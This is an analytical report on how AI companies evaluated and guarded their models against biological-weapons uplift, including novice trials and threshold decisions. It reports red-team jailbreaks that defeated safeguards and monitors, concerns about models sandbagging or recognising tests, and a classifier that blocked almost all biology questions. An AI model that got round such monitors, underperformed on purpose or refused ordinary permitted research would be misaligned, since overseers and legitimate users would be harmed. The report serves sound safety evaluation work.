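Sixteen experienced red teamers also tried to defeat a pre-release version of the agent, with early versions of these automated checks in place. They submitted 179 reports, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It found the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring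 the agent's reasoning and tool use. That monitoring could become a single point of failure.

The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had shown the institute the monitors' reasoning and the text of the content policy, which made the attacks easier to find than they would be for an outsider. OpenAI fixed all seven but had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest when it published the card. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this may have been the first time a government body directly helped make a model safer.

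OpenAI claimed that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. That claim is too strong, because OpenAI also accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. Its more defensible claim was that such a jailbreak would be hard to find and that OpenAI would probably notice and respond before an attacker had finished.

### A trial with novices

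OpenAI also tested whether the protected agent helped people without a background in biology. Some were experienced red teamers, and others were contractors trained in other sciences or engineering. Each person took two 60-minute quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing a biological agent, which was a toxin in one quiz and a bacterium in the other. They used ChatGPT agent for one quiz and search engines but no language model for the other. The table shows the average scores with 95% confidence intervals.

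| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

OpenAI tested whether the agent had raised scores by more than 0.6 standard deviations, which it counted as a large effect, and found no evidence that it had. The p-values were 0.95 and 0.99, so the reverse test, of whether the effect was below 0.6, would give about 0.05 and 0.01. The results are therefore evidence against a large effect, not just a failure to detect one in a trial that was too small. A moderate benefit is still possible. The toxin scores are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15.

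The trial can't show why the gain was small. The safeguards may have blocked useful help, or the agent may have had little to offer. A third group with a helpful-only agent could have settled this, and would also have given OpenAI some direct evidence on whether the agent belonged above the High threshold. Anthropic had included such a group in its own jailbreak trial.

OpenAI used the result to argue that users were unlikely to piece together dangerous information from many harmless-looking requests. A one-hour quiz is weak support for this claim because OpenAI expected a real attacker to work with the model for weeks or months.

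The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed OpenAI's approach. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran praised the company for acting without definitive evidence of risk, publishing a detailed card and bringing in outside testers. But Teran also asked how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for trusted access without holding back useful work, and how quickly it would detect and stop an attacker. OpenAI's tests partly answered the first question. Its only test of detection and response was to send two days of red-team traffic through its review process, where staff found and banned all the active testers.

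### Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

On 1 August, Google DeepMind reported that its reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might also be close to a dangerous level. The model explores several lines of thought in parallel, and its training included reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Only subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use it, with a daily limit on requests, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*.

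Google DeepMind's policy defines "critical capability levels" and sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model is approaching one. A model reaches the first CBRN level if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with having no generative AI. The company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold but that the company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level.

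The Decoder blurred this distinction when it wrote that reaching the alert threshold meant the model could significantly help people develop weapons of mass destruction. That is close to the definition of the critical level, and Google DeepMind had not decided whether the model had reached that level.

Google DeepMind ran a full set of tests because Deep Think was much stronger than its predecessor. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 34.8%, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also beat earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test the company reported, including an early version of SecureBio's virology test.

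The alert depended mainly on the model's general capabilities and the opinions of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external. They estimated how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They found substantial uplift over web searches at some stages of an attack. But the model did not consistently get users past all the main obstacles, and outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Google DeepMind did not publish the experts' estimates.

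The company took a precautionary approach, as OpenAI had. It added measures to block dangerous answers, automated and human review of how people used the model, and penalties for abusive accounts. It said an internal safety case showed that these measures dealt with the risks it had identified. It did not publish that document or figures on how often the measures worked, so outsiders could check much less than they could for ChatGPT agent.

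### GPT-5

GPT-5 is a system that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High. (Summaries that give its rating as Medium are wrong, as OpenAI had dropped that level in April.)

OpenAI repeated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices, but it gave a different reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High. It said the model "remains on the cusp" of High and that it was applying the safeguards "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for more capable updates.

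The results were close to o3's. The table gives SecureBio's scores for the two models and for Grok 4, which xAI released in July.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, text only | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| Practical knowledge for work with human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% |
| Practical help with molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% |
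| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% |

A helpful-only gpt-5-thinking also scored almost the same as the helpful-only o3 on a long virology design task, 0.825 to 0.830. It did slightly worse at automating laboratory equipment. ChatGPT agent still had the highest score on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI introduced one new test, TroubleshootingBench, to prevent models from finding published protocols online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves and added realistic mistakes. The test has three questions about each procedure. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile among 12 experts. gpt-5-thinking scored higher than any other model, but only one percentage point above o3.

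These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's argument from three weeks earlier. In July it said that small gains could have pushed its models past the High threshold, but in August it described a newer model as still below it. Both statements could be true if the agent's ability to search and combine sources explained the difference, but OpenAI did not offer that explanation, and GPT-5 could browse the web too. Treating a model as High was therefore a decision about which safeguards to use, and it did not show that OpenAI had measured a new level of capability.

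GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High and offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. OpenAI can't always tell whether a dangerous request comes from the developer or from one of the developer's customers. It introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user, so OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole product. If OpenAI suspects misuse, it can hold back an answer until the monitor has checked it.

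OpenAI reused the agent's monitors but changed how it trained the model to handle dangerous topics. The new method, "safe completions", rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the rules, so the model can give a general answer where it might once have refused. On the red teamers' difficult biology prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave safe responses 92% of the time, compared with 83% for o3.

Nineteen people with PhDs in biology spent about 380 hours trying to break the safeguards through the API. They reported 46 possible jailbreaks, but only three produced specific information that OpenAI thought would be useful in practice, and OpenAI said its monitor would have blocked those answers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which again had inside information, found one jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was still fixing this jailbreak when it published the card on the day of release.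 The company said anyone developing the attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

### From inability to safeguards

Until May 2025, the leading companies justified releasing their models by claiming that the models lacked dangerous abilities. By the end of August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that month on his blog, AI Lab Watch, that the case for releasing these models now depended on safeguards, which would have to prevent misuse even if a model had dangerous abilities (*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, 2025).

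Treating ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High made some of the older disputes less important. Critics had complained that OpenAI never showed that o1 and o3 were unable to help novices, and the company no longer had to show this for the newer models. But it now had to show that its safeguards worked against people trying to defeat them. One good result before release is not enough to show that, because attackers can keep looking for new jailbreaks, whereas a model's knowledge of biology stays much the same after release unless the developer updates it.

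Stein-Perlman thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent but incomplete evidence that their safeguards against misuse were fairly robust. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how well its safeguards worked. He was more worried about the theft of model weights. OpenAI listed several kinds of security control in the agent's card but did not say which types of attacker they could stop. Google DeepMind claimed to meet only the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Stein-Perlman found that claim credible but thought current models needed the third.

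Safeguards on one product are also less useful if an attacker can use a similar model with weaker safeguards. Grok 4 scored about as well as GPT-5 on three of SecureBio's four tests, but xAI had released it without publishing any safety information. Transformer reported that Grok 4 gave testers detailed instructions for making nerve agents. In August, xAI said it had added filters for biological and chemical weapons. Stein-Perlman found that Grok 4 still did not refuse direct requests about making a nerve agent, although he acknowledged that xAI might have intended its filters to be narrow.

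## September 2025 to December 2026: later models and the next threshold

By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were protecting their most capable models as if those models could help a novice make a weapon. They still had to decide which smaller models needed the same protections, and whether their best models had reached the next threshold, which concerns experts, well-funded teams and new kinds of weapon.

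By December 2026 the stricter protections had spread to mid-sized and fast models. Both companies still placed their best models below the next threshold, but Anthropic was less sure than a year earlier.

### Smaller models come under the stricter protections

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-sized model, under ASL-3 in September 2025. It had kept the previous version, Sonnet 4, at ASL-2 in May. Anthropic raised the level because Sonnet 4.5 did better on many tests than Opus 4.1, a larger model already under ASL-3. As with Opus 4, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model crossed the novice threshold, though it had not found that it did.

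Anthropic based the decision on automated tests. Its policy required a comprehensive assessment only for a "notably more capable" model. A model qualified if its results on risk-related tests suggested at least four times as much effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It also qualified once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. Sonnet 4.5 met neither condition, so the policy required no further testing, but Anthropic still ran its automated tests for both ASL-3 and ASL-4.

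Anthropic then released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026. It scored at or below the level of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, and Anthropic gave it the same ASL-3 protections. These scores are good evidence that Sonnet 4.6 needed no more protection than Opus 4.6, but they are not evidence that it needed as much.

In May 2025, Anthropic had kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 after a similar comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By 2026 the obvious model to compare against was already under ASL-3, so a new model would have had to be clearly weaker to be released under a lower standard. ASL-3 had become the default for the Sonnet line without a new finding about how much these models could help a novice.

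When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated only the slower reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in 2026, was the first of its fast "Instant" models to get that rating, according to Tokenfeed's *OpenAI's fastest model is now a biosecurity concern*.

### CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 become CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's later ratings use the names of its 2026 thresholds. CB-1, the narrower novice threshold, replaced CBRN-3, and CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, replaced CBRN-4.

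The next threshold changed more. CBRN-4 concerned help to state weapons programmes, whereas CB-2 concerns whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist. A model meets CB-2 only if a well-resourced team could use it to complete the whole project, from design to deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the policy changes since the previous edition.

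The new wording is easier to test, because a company can at least check whether people using a model produce work as good as a leading specialist's. Help to a hypothetical state programme is hard to measure, and Anthropic had complained since the Opus 4.5 system card that parts of CBRN-4 involved "fundamental epistemic uncertainty".

But CB-2 also leaves out some of what CBRN-4 covered. A state programme that already employs the right specialists doesn't need a model to replace them, but might still work much faster with a model's help. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, to be below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the 2025 wording of CBRN-4, Anthropic would have found it difficult to say that and still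 place the model below the threshold.

The table shows how the companies' judgements changed. Anthropic also applied the new names to Opus 5, a model no more capable overall than the public version of Mythos 5.

| Model | Date | Novice threshold | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Not ruled out, ASL-3 applied | "Well below" it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | ASL-3 applied | Not crossed |
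| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | ASL-3 applied, as for Opus 4.6 | Not crossed, but "increasingly difficult" to rule out |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, a less clear judgement |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Treated as crossed | Not crossed |
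| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | High | Below Critical |

Claude Sonnet 5, another smaller model released in mid-2026, raised less concern. Anthropic thought it would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, but was uncertain about this.

In May 2025, Anthropic had brought in ASL-3 because it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold. In September 2026, it concluded that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, though it said in the same paragraph that it was unsure. To make up for the doubt, it restricted access to the model's abilities in dual-use biology, research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It did the same for Mythos 5, which it had also judged to be below the threshold.

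### The older tests stop telling models apart

Anthropic still ran three of its older automated tests on Mythos 5.1. The next table compares its results on the two virology tests with those of Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3.

| Test | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.83 | 0.81 | Anthropic's cutoff, 0.80 |
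| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.72 | 0.87 | Anthropic's cutoff, 0.80 |
| SecureBio's virology test | Above the experts | 0.58 | Expert average, 0.221 |

On the first task, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 4, which was released 16 months earlier. The two scores may not be comparable, since Anthropic counted the best of five attempts for Opus 4 and may have scored Mythos 5.1 differently. Even so, this task did not show that Mythos 5.1 was the stronger model. Anthropic has also changed how it interprets a score above 0.80. In 2025 such a score was supposed to indicate that a model needed ASL-3, and in 2026 Anthropic called it "notable".

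SecureBio's test has a similar problem. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the expert average, but so did Mythos 5, at 0.59, and Opus 5 was close behind at 0.55. Before Anthropic's latest update to the software that runs the test, Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 0.56, so the update alone reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, and the ranking hardly matters when all three models score so far above the experts.

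In the third test, a model must design DNA that suppliers' screening would miss. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, well short of even the "low concern" level. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it found that the automatic grading could pass designs that would not work in a living cell and fail some that might. Neither a high nor a low score is therefore good evidence of how dangerous a model is.

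Anthropic also dropped LAB-Bench from its biological risk tests. The benchmark was still used for Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, seven months after Anthropic had called it saturated, but not for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic gave two different accounts of whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the novice threshold. In the summary of the system card, it wrote that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the detailed section, it wrote that the model "may cross" the threshold and that it was difficult to be fully confident either way. The second account fits the evidence better, because the tests measured written and computer-based work.

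Anthropic also said it may spend less time testing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the protections for that threshold are already in place. This is sensible if the only purpose of a test is to choose protections, but it means the public learns less about how much the models help novices. That information matters to anyone deciding how to regulate the models or judging how dangerous a stolen copy would be.

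The tests that replaced the old ones are mostly about research skill:

- Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on a task in which the model designs RNA sequences without being told how they will be scored. It compared the results with those of 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology.
- A second task with Dyno tests whether a model can predict how changes to the shell of a virus used in gene therapy would affect it. The comparison is with specialised protein models.
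- OpenAI's Bio-Probe asks a model to estimate how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet published.
- OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench asks for new computational methods in biology and marks their accuracy and originality separately.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the two OpenAI tests, which the company calls exploratory. Using unpublished results avoids the contamination that affected deep research and o3, but 21 experiments is a very small sample. If a model predicted half of them correctly, the standard error would be about 11 percentage points, so only a large difference between two models would be convincing.

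OpenAI has kept more of its older tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model released on 30 October, includes ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and virology troubleshooting. It also includes several prediction tasks, one on the same kind of virus shell that Anthropic uses.

These newer tests mostly measure what a model could do for a skilled researcher. None of them replaces the saturated tests for measuring how much a model could help a beginner.

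### Could a model stand in for a leading specialist?

Anthropic bases its CB-2 decisions mainly on exercises with people. Experts in biological and chemical defence, virology and biosecurity used a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training to develop catastrophic scenarios. They then rated how much it had helped, from 0 to 4.

A score of 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. A score of 3 meant using it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The definition of the top score is close to that of CB-2, and no expert has yet given that score to any model.

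The biologists' median rating was 2. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 thought the new model was no better, and some thought it was worse. Two chemists rated it equal to Mythos 5 and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches. The chemists' testing was progress, since Anthropic had run no chemical tests of its own in 2025, but the gap between their ratings shows how much the result depends on who does the testing.

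A second exercise dealt more directly with replacing specialists. Frontier Design Group, an outside partner, formed five teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and received the highest mark for innovation. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details that the model missed.

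This is a striking result for a model that Anthropic placed below CB-2, but it can be consistent with that placement. The plant specialists were experts in the field, whereas CB-2 concerns a handful of world-leading experts. The threshold also requires a team to carry out a whole project, and these teams only wrote plans. No team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model contributed to the generalists' success. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried to do it without one.

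Anthropic's fellows, who have backgrounds in science and engineering, also tried to design a novel or enhanced agent. The model helped them a great deal to choose and refine an approach, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of gaps in the laboratory and operational details. The fellows had to use their own knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

Anthropic said it placed the model below CB-2 mainly because the model had few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and a poor sense of its own reliability, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Testers found that it kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. It was too optimistic at first but corrected itself readily when challenged. Some of its estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others turned out to be guesses.

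Such errors are a real obstacle for a team that lacks the specialist who would have spotted them. However, Anthropic warned that the errors might be more pronounced in the version its testers used, which had no refusal training, and it was trying to fix them. If the errors come partly from how Anthropic prepared that version, someone who stole the weights and removed the refusals another way might end up with a more reliable model than the one the experts rated.

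Anthropic reported a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2, which was released on 9 November 2026. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The teams had 16 hours, or about two working days, so on this estimate the model saved nearly seven-eighths of the time. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it.

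Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 cited only loosely relevant papers and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, which could have lowered their results. The model helped people produce plans much faster, but graders did not think the plans would work. The time saved brings a team closer to a weapon only if the team can also find and fix the plans' faults.

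thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2 but objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have changed the decision. He was not convinced that these exercises would reveal a decisive improvement before it happened. AI Lab Watch had made the first of these complaints about OpenAI's rating of o3 in 2025, and it has more force when the threshold concerns novel weapons. If a company wrongly places a model below the novice threshold, the protections for that threshold may still be in place as a precaution, as they were for ChatGPT agent. The precautions for a model near CB-2 are newer and, as Anthropic's changes to them show, still unsettled.

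MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted how much the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. MCNAIR could find no automated test for CB-2 newer than the RNA design task, which Anthropic had introduced with Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in June, September and November. Organising dozens of scientists for every release will be difficult at that pace, and the tests that need less human work tend to saturate.

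### GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in two versions, Astra and Sol, on 17 November 2026 and rated both High in biology and chemistry. It said they "meet" the High threshold, whereas in 2025 it wrote that it had no definitive evidence about ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The firmer wording may not reflect firmer evidence, because OpenAI has acknowledged treating models as above a threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

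OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups the biology tests by whether they assess High or the next level, Critical. This grouping shows which evidence applies to each level more clearly than the o3 card did.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi wrote that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. He doubted that the models belonged at Critical but was not confident that they didn't.

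A model can reach Critical by completing the whole process without human help. In one of the new exercises, Sequitur Research, an outside company, asked Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory project and design checks on the results. Turner describes the exercise as a measure of how much of the workflow the model can complete on its own. A simulation leaves out contamination, faulty equipment and samples that fail for no obvious reason, so a good result would show that the model can plan and direct such work, but not that the work would succeed.

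SecureBio also tested Astra before its release. It got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biology.

A stronger model might score slightly lower because of chance, a saturated test, or sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can because it recognises a test. Sandbagging worried thezvi because OpenAI had reported that Astra showed more signs than the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, of knowing when it was being evaluated.

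Anthropic's models showed the same trend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicion of being tested was more common in Mythos 5.2 and its public version than in any other recent Claude model. Awareness of a test is not evidence of sandbagging, and Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of it. But a rating below a threshold is reliable only if low scores reflect what the model can do. Developers have long dealt with refusals by testing versions without refusal training, which doesn't help if a model underperforms for other reasons.

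SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of Astra rarely refused requests for help with avoiding DNA screening when its automated biology classifiers were switched off. This left only the model's own training to make it refuse. Earlier OpenAI models tested in the same way had refused more often. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test. Versions with all the safeguards in place had refused throughout.

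An outside tester therefore found the weakness before the public could exploit it, and the other layers would have compensated for it until it was fixed. It is less certain that the repair works outside that test, because OpenAI knew which requests had failed. A perfect score on those requests is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new ones would be.

OpenAI has also shown what it might do if a model reached Critical in biology. GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI deployed it broadly in September with additional safeguards. A Critical rating in biology would not automatically prevent a model's release either. As with High in 2025, the decision would depend on whether OpenAI thought its safeguards were good enough.

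### Blocked questions and vetted access

From June 2026, Anthropic sold its best model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted.

When a classifier flagged a biology question put to Fable 5, the system passed it to Opus 4.8, an older model, so researchers usually got a weaker answer rather than a refusal. But the classifier also flagged a lot of ordinary biology. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of questions triggered the switch.

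Anthropic did not dispute this. It wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" so that people in other fields could use it. It argued that a dangerous request can look just like legitimate research, and that skilled attackers know how to exploit this. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

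That argument explains why Fable's biology safeguards went further than those for Opus 4. A novice usually has to ask for obviously dangerous help, which a narrow classifier can recognise. An expert working for a state can split a project into questions that any laboratory might ask, so the only sure way to refuse that expert is to refuse everyone who asks similar questions.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts. The new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to another model, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Fable could now answer everyday questions about health and education, interpret laboratory results and help doctors with more clinical work. The classifier still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic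 acknowledged that it would still catch some very low-risk requests.

Fable 5.2 reduced biology blocks by about another 40% compared with Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, but Help Net Security reports that they still block most biology research tasks. The changes therefore mostly helped patients, students and doctors, and did much less for the scientists who had the strongest professional reason to want the best model.

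It is unclear how much safety the switch to Opus 5 provides. On SecureBio's virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so a virologist or an attacker whose question went to the weaker model might notice little difference. Anthropic is concerned about long research projects, where Mythos could be further ahead than a question set can show. Opus 5 also has its own classifiers for weapons-related content. But if the two models are also close on research, the switch inconveniences scientists while withholding little from an attacker.

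Anthropic accommodates researchers mainly through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets vetted people and organisations use Mythos with looser biology safeguards. It had recently expanded the programme when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI, which had announced plans for trusted access in 2025, offers GPT-Rosalind-6 in a similar way. It combines this "trust-based access" with biological and chemical safeguards on the model itself.

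Vetting separates a vaccine researcher from an attacker better than reading their questions, which may be identical. The difficulty is then deciding whom to trust. An established company or university can document its staff and their work more easily than a small start-up or a scientist working alone. An attacker could also steal a vetted customer's login details or already work for an approved organisation, so the developer still has to monitor how approved customers use the model.

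## Do the test scores predict help to a novice in a laboratory?

By late 2026, the best models far outscored specialists on written virology tests, but few researchers had tested whether a model also helps a beginner with physical laboratory work. In the largest trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, access to the models did not clearly change how many people finished the work.

### What the written tests leave out

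In June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests of eight AI developers. It did not find strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Like the developers, Epoch thought these sets were better at ruling out a risk than at confirming one. It found SecureBio's virology test the most informative because its questions require practical knowledge that is hard to find online. WMDP, the public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, often resembled a science quiz, and the artificial errors in ProtocolQA might not resemble real ones.

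Epoch found the other tests, such as red teaming and planning trials, harder to judge because developers published so little about them. It accepted that some details might help an attacker, but developers also left out details that seemed harmless, such as the range of possible scores. They had an incentive to test too lightly, since finding a risk would mean more safety work. Developers rarely ran one another's tests, so nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, although Epoch considered that model about as capable as Opus 4.

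The tests did not cover the skills people learn through physical practice, which Epoch called somatic tacit knowledge. They also barely covered access to a laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to set up unnoticed.

Epoch still thought the risk was plausible and that Anthropic was "largely justified" in applying ASL-3, because the tests covered a good part of the work and the models did well on that part. Many people also already have access to a laboratory, and expert virologists did not seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles.

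This argument rests on uncertainty, and it would apply to almost any capable model until the tests changed. Only better tests could show that the protections were unnecessary. Epoch suggested running laboratory trials regularly, perhaps every six months.

### How much does laboratory experience matter?

Anthropic had already run a small laboratory trial in 2024. Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the others with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude helped. However, everyone did surprisingly well, even those without Claude, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many had suggested.

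The result is at most weak evidence, because only eight people took part and the tasks were fairly easy. Anthropic did not give the success rates or say which version of Claude it had used. If beginners can manage laboratory work with only the internet, inexperience offers less protection than people hoped, but a model can also help them less.

In October 2026, SecureBio scientists argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different lengths of time to learn. They estimated that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol correctly, or to recognise a common failure, would take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions would take months to years, and learning to diagnose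 an undocumented failure would take years.

They argued that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic skills, which hundreds of thousands of people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and around 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most learn it from teachers and colleagues. A person working alone and in secret would not have that help unless a model could provide it.

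Other scientists put more weight on the more difficult skills. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times for *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. According to the article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time.

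Troubleshooting is also what models seem to do best in written tests. If their advice works as well in the laboratory, a beginner might not need years of experience. Otherwise, high scores in virology troubleshooting are a poor guide to what a beginner could achieve. Only a trial with people can show which is true.

### Large gains on a computer

Trials in which people work at a computer have found large benefits from using language models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers, mostly from Scale AI and SecureBio, used eight sets of tasks, including SecureBio's virology test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

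Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, switching between using only the internet and using models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, did the coding and design tasks either with only the internet or with models. The models included o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it.

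Zhang and colleagues reported that people with the models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is a large gain, but people with the models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

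On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also outscored the experts on practical knowledge of human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but not on molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these comparisons don't show that the novices had become as capable as specialists.

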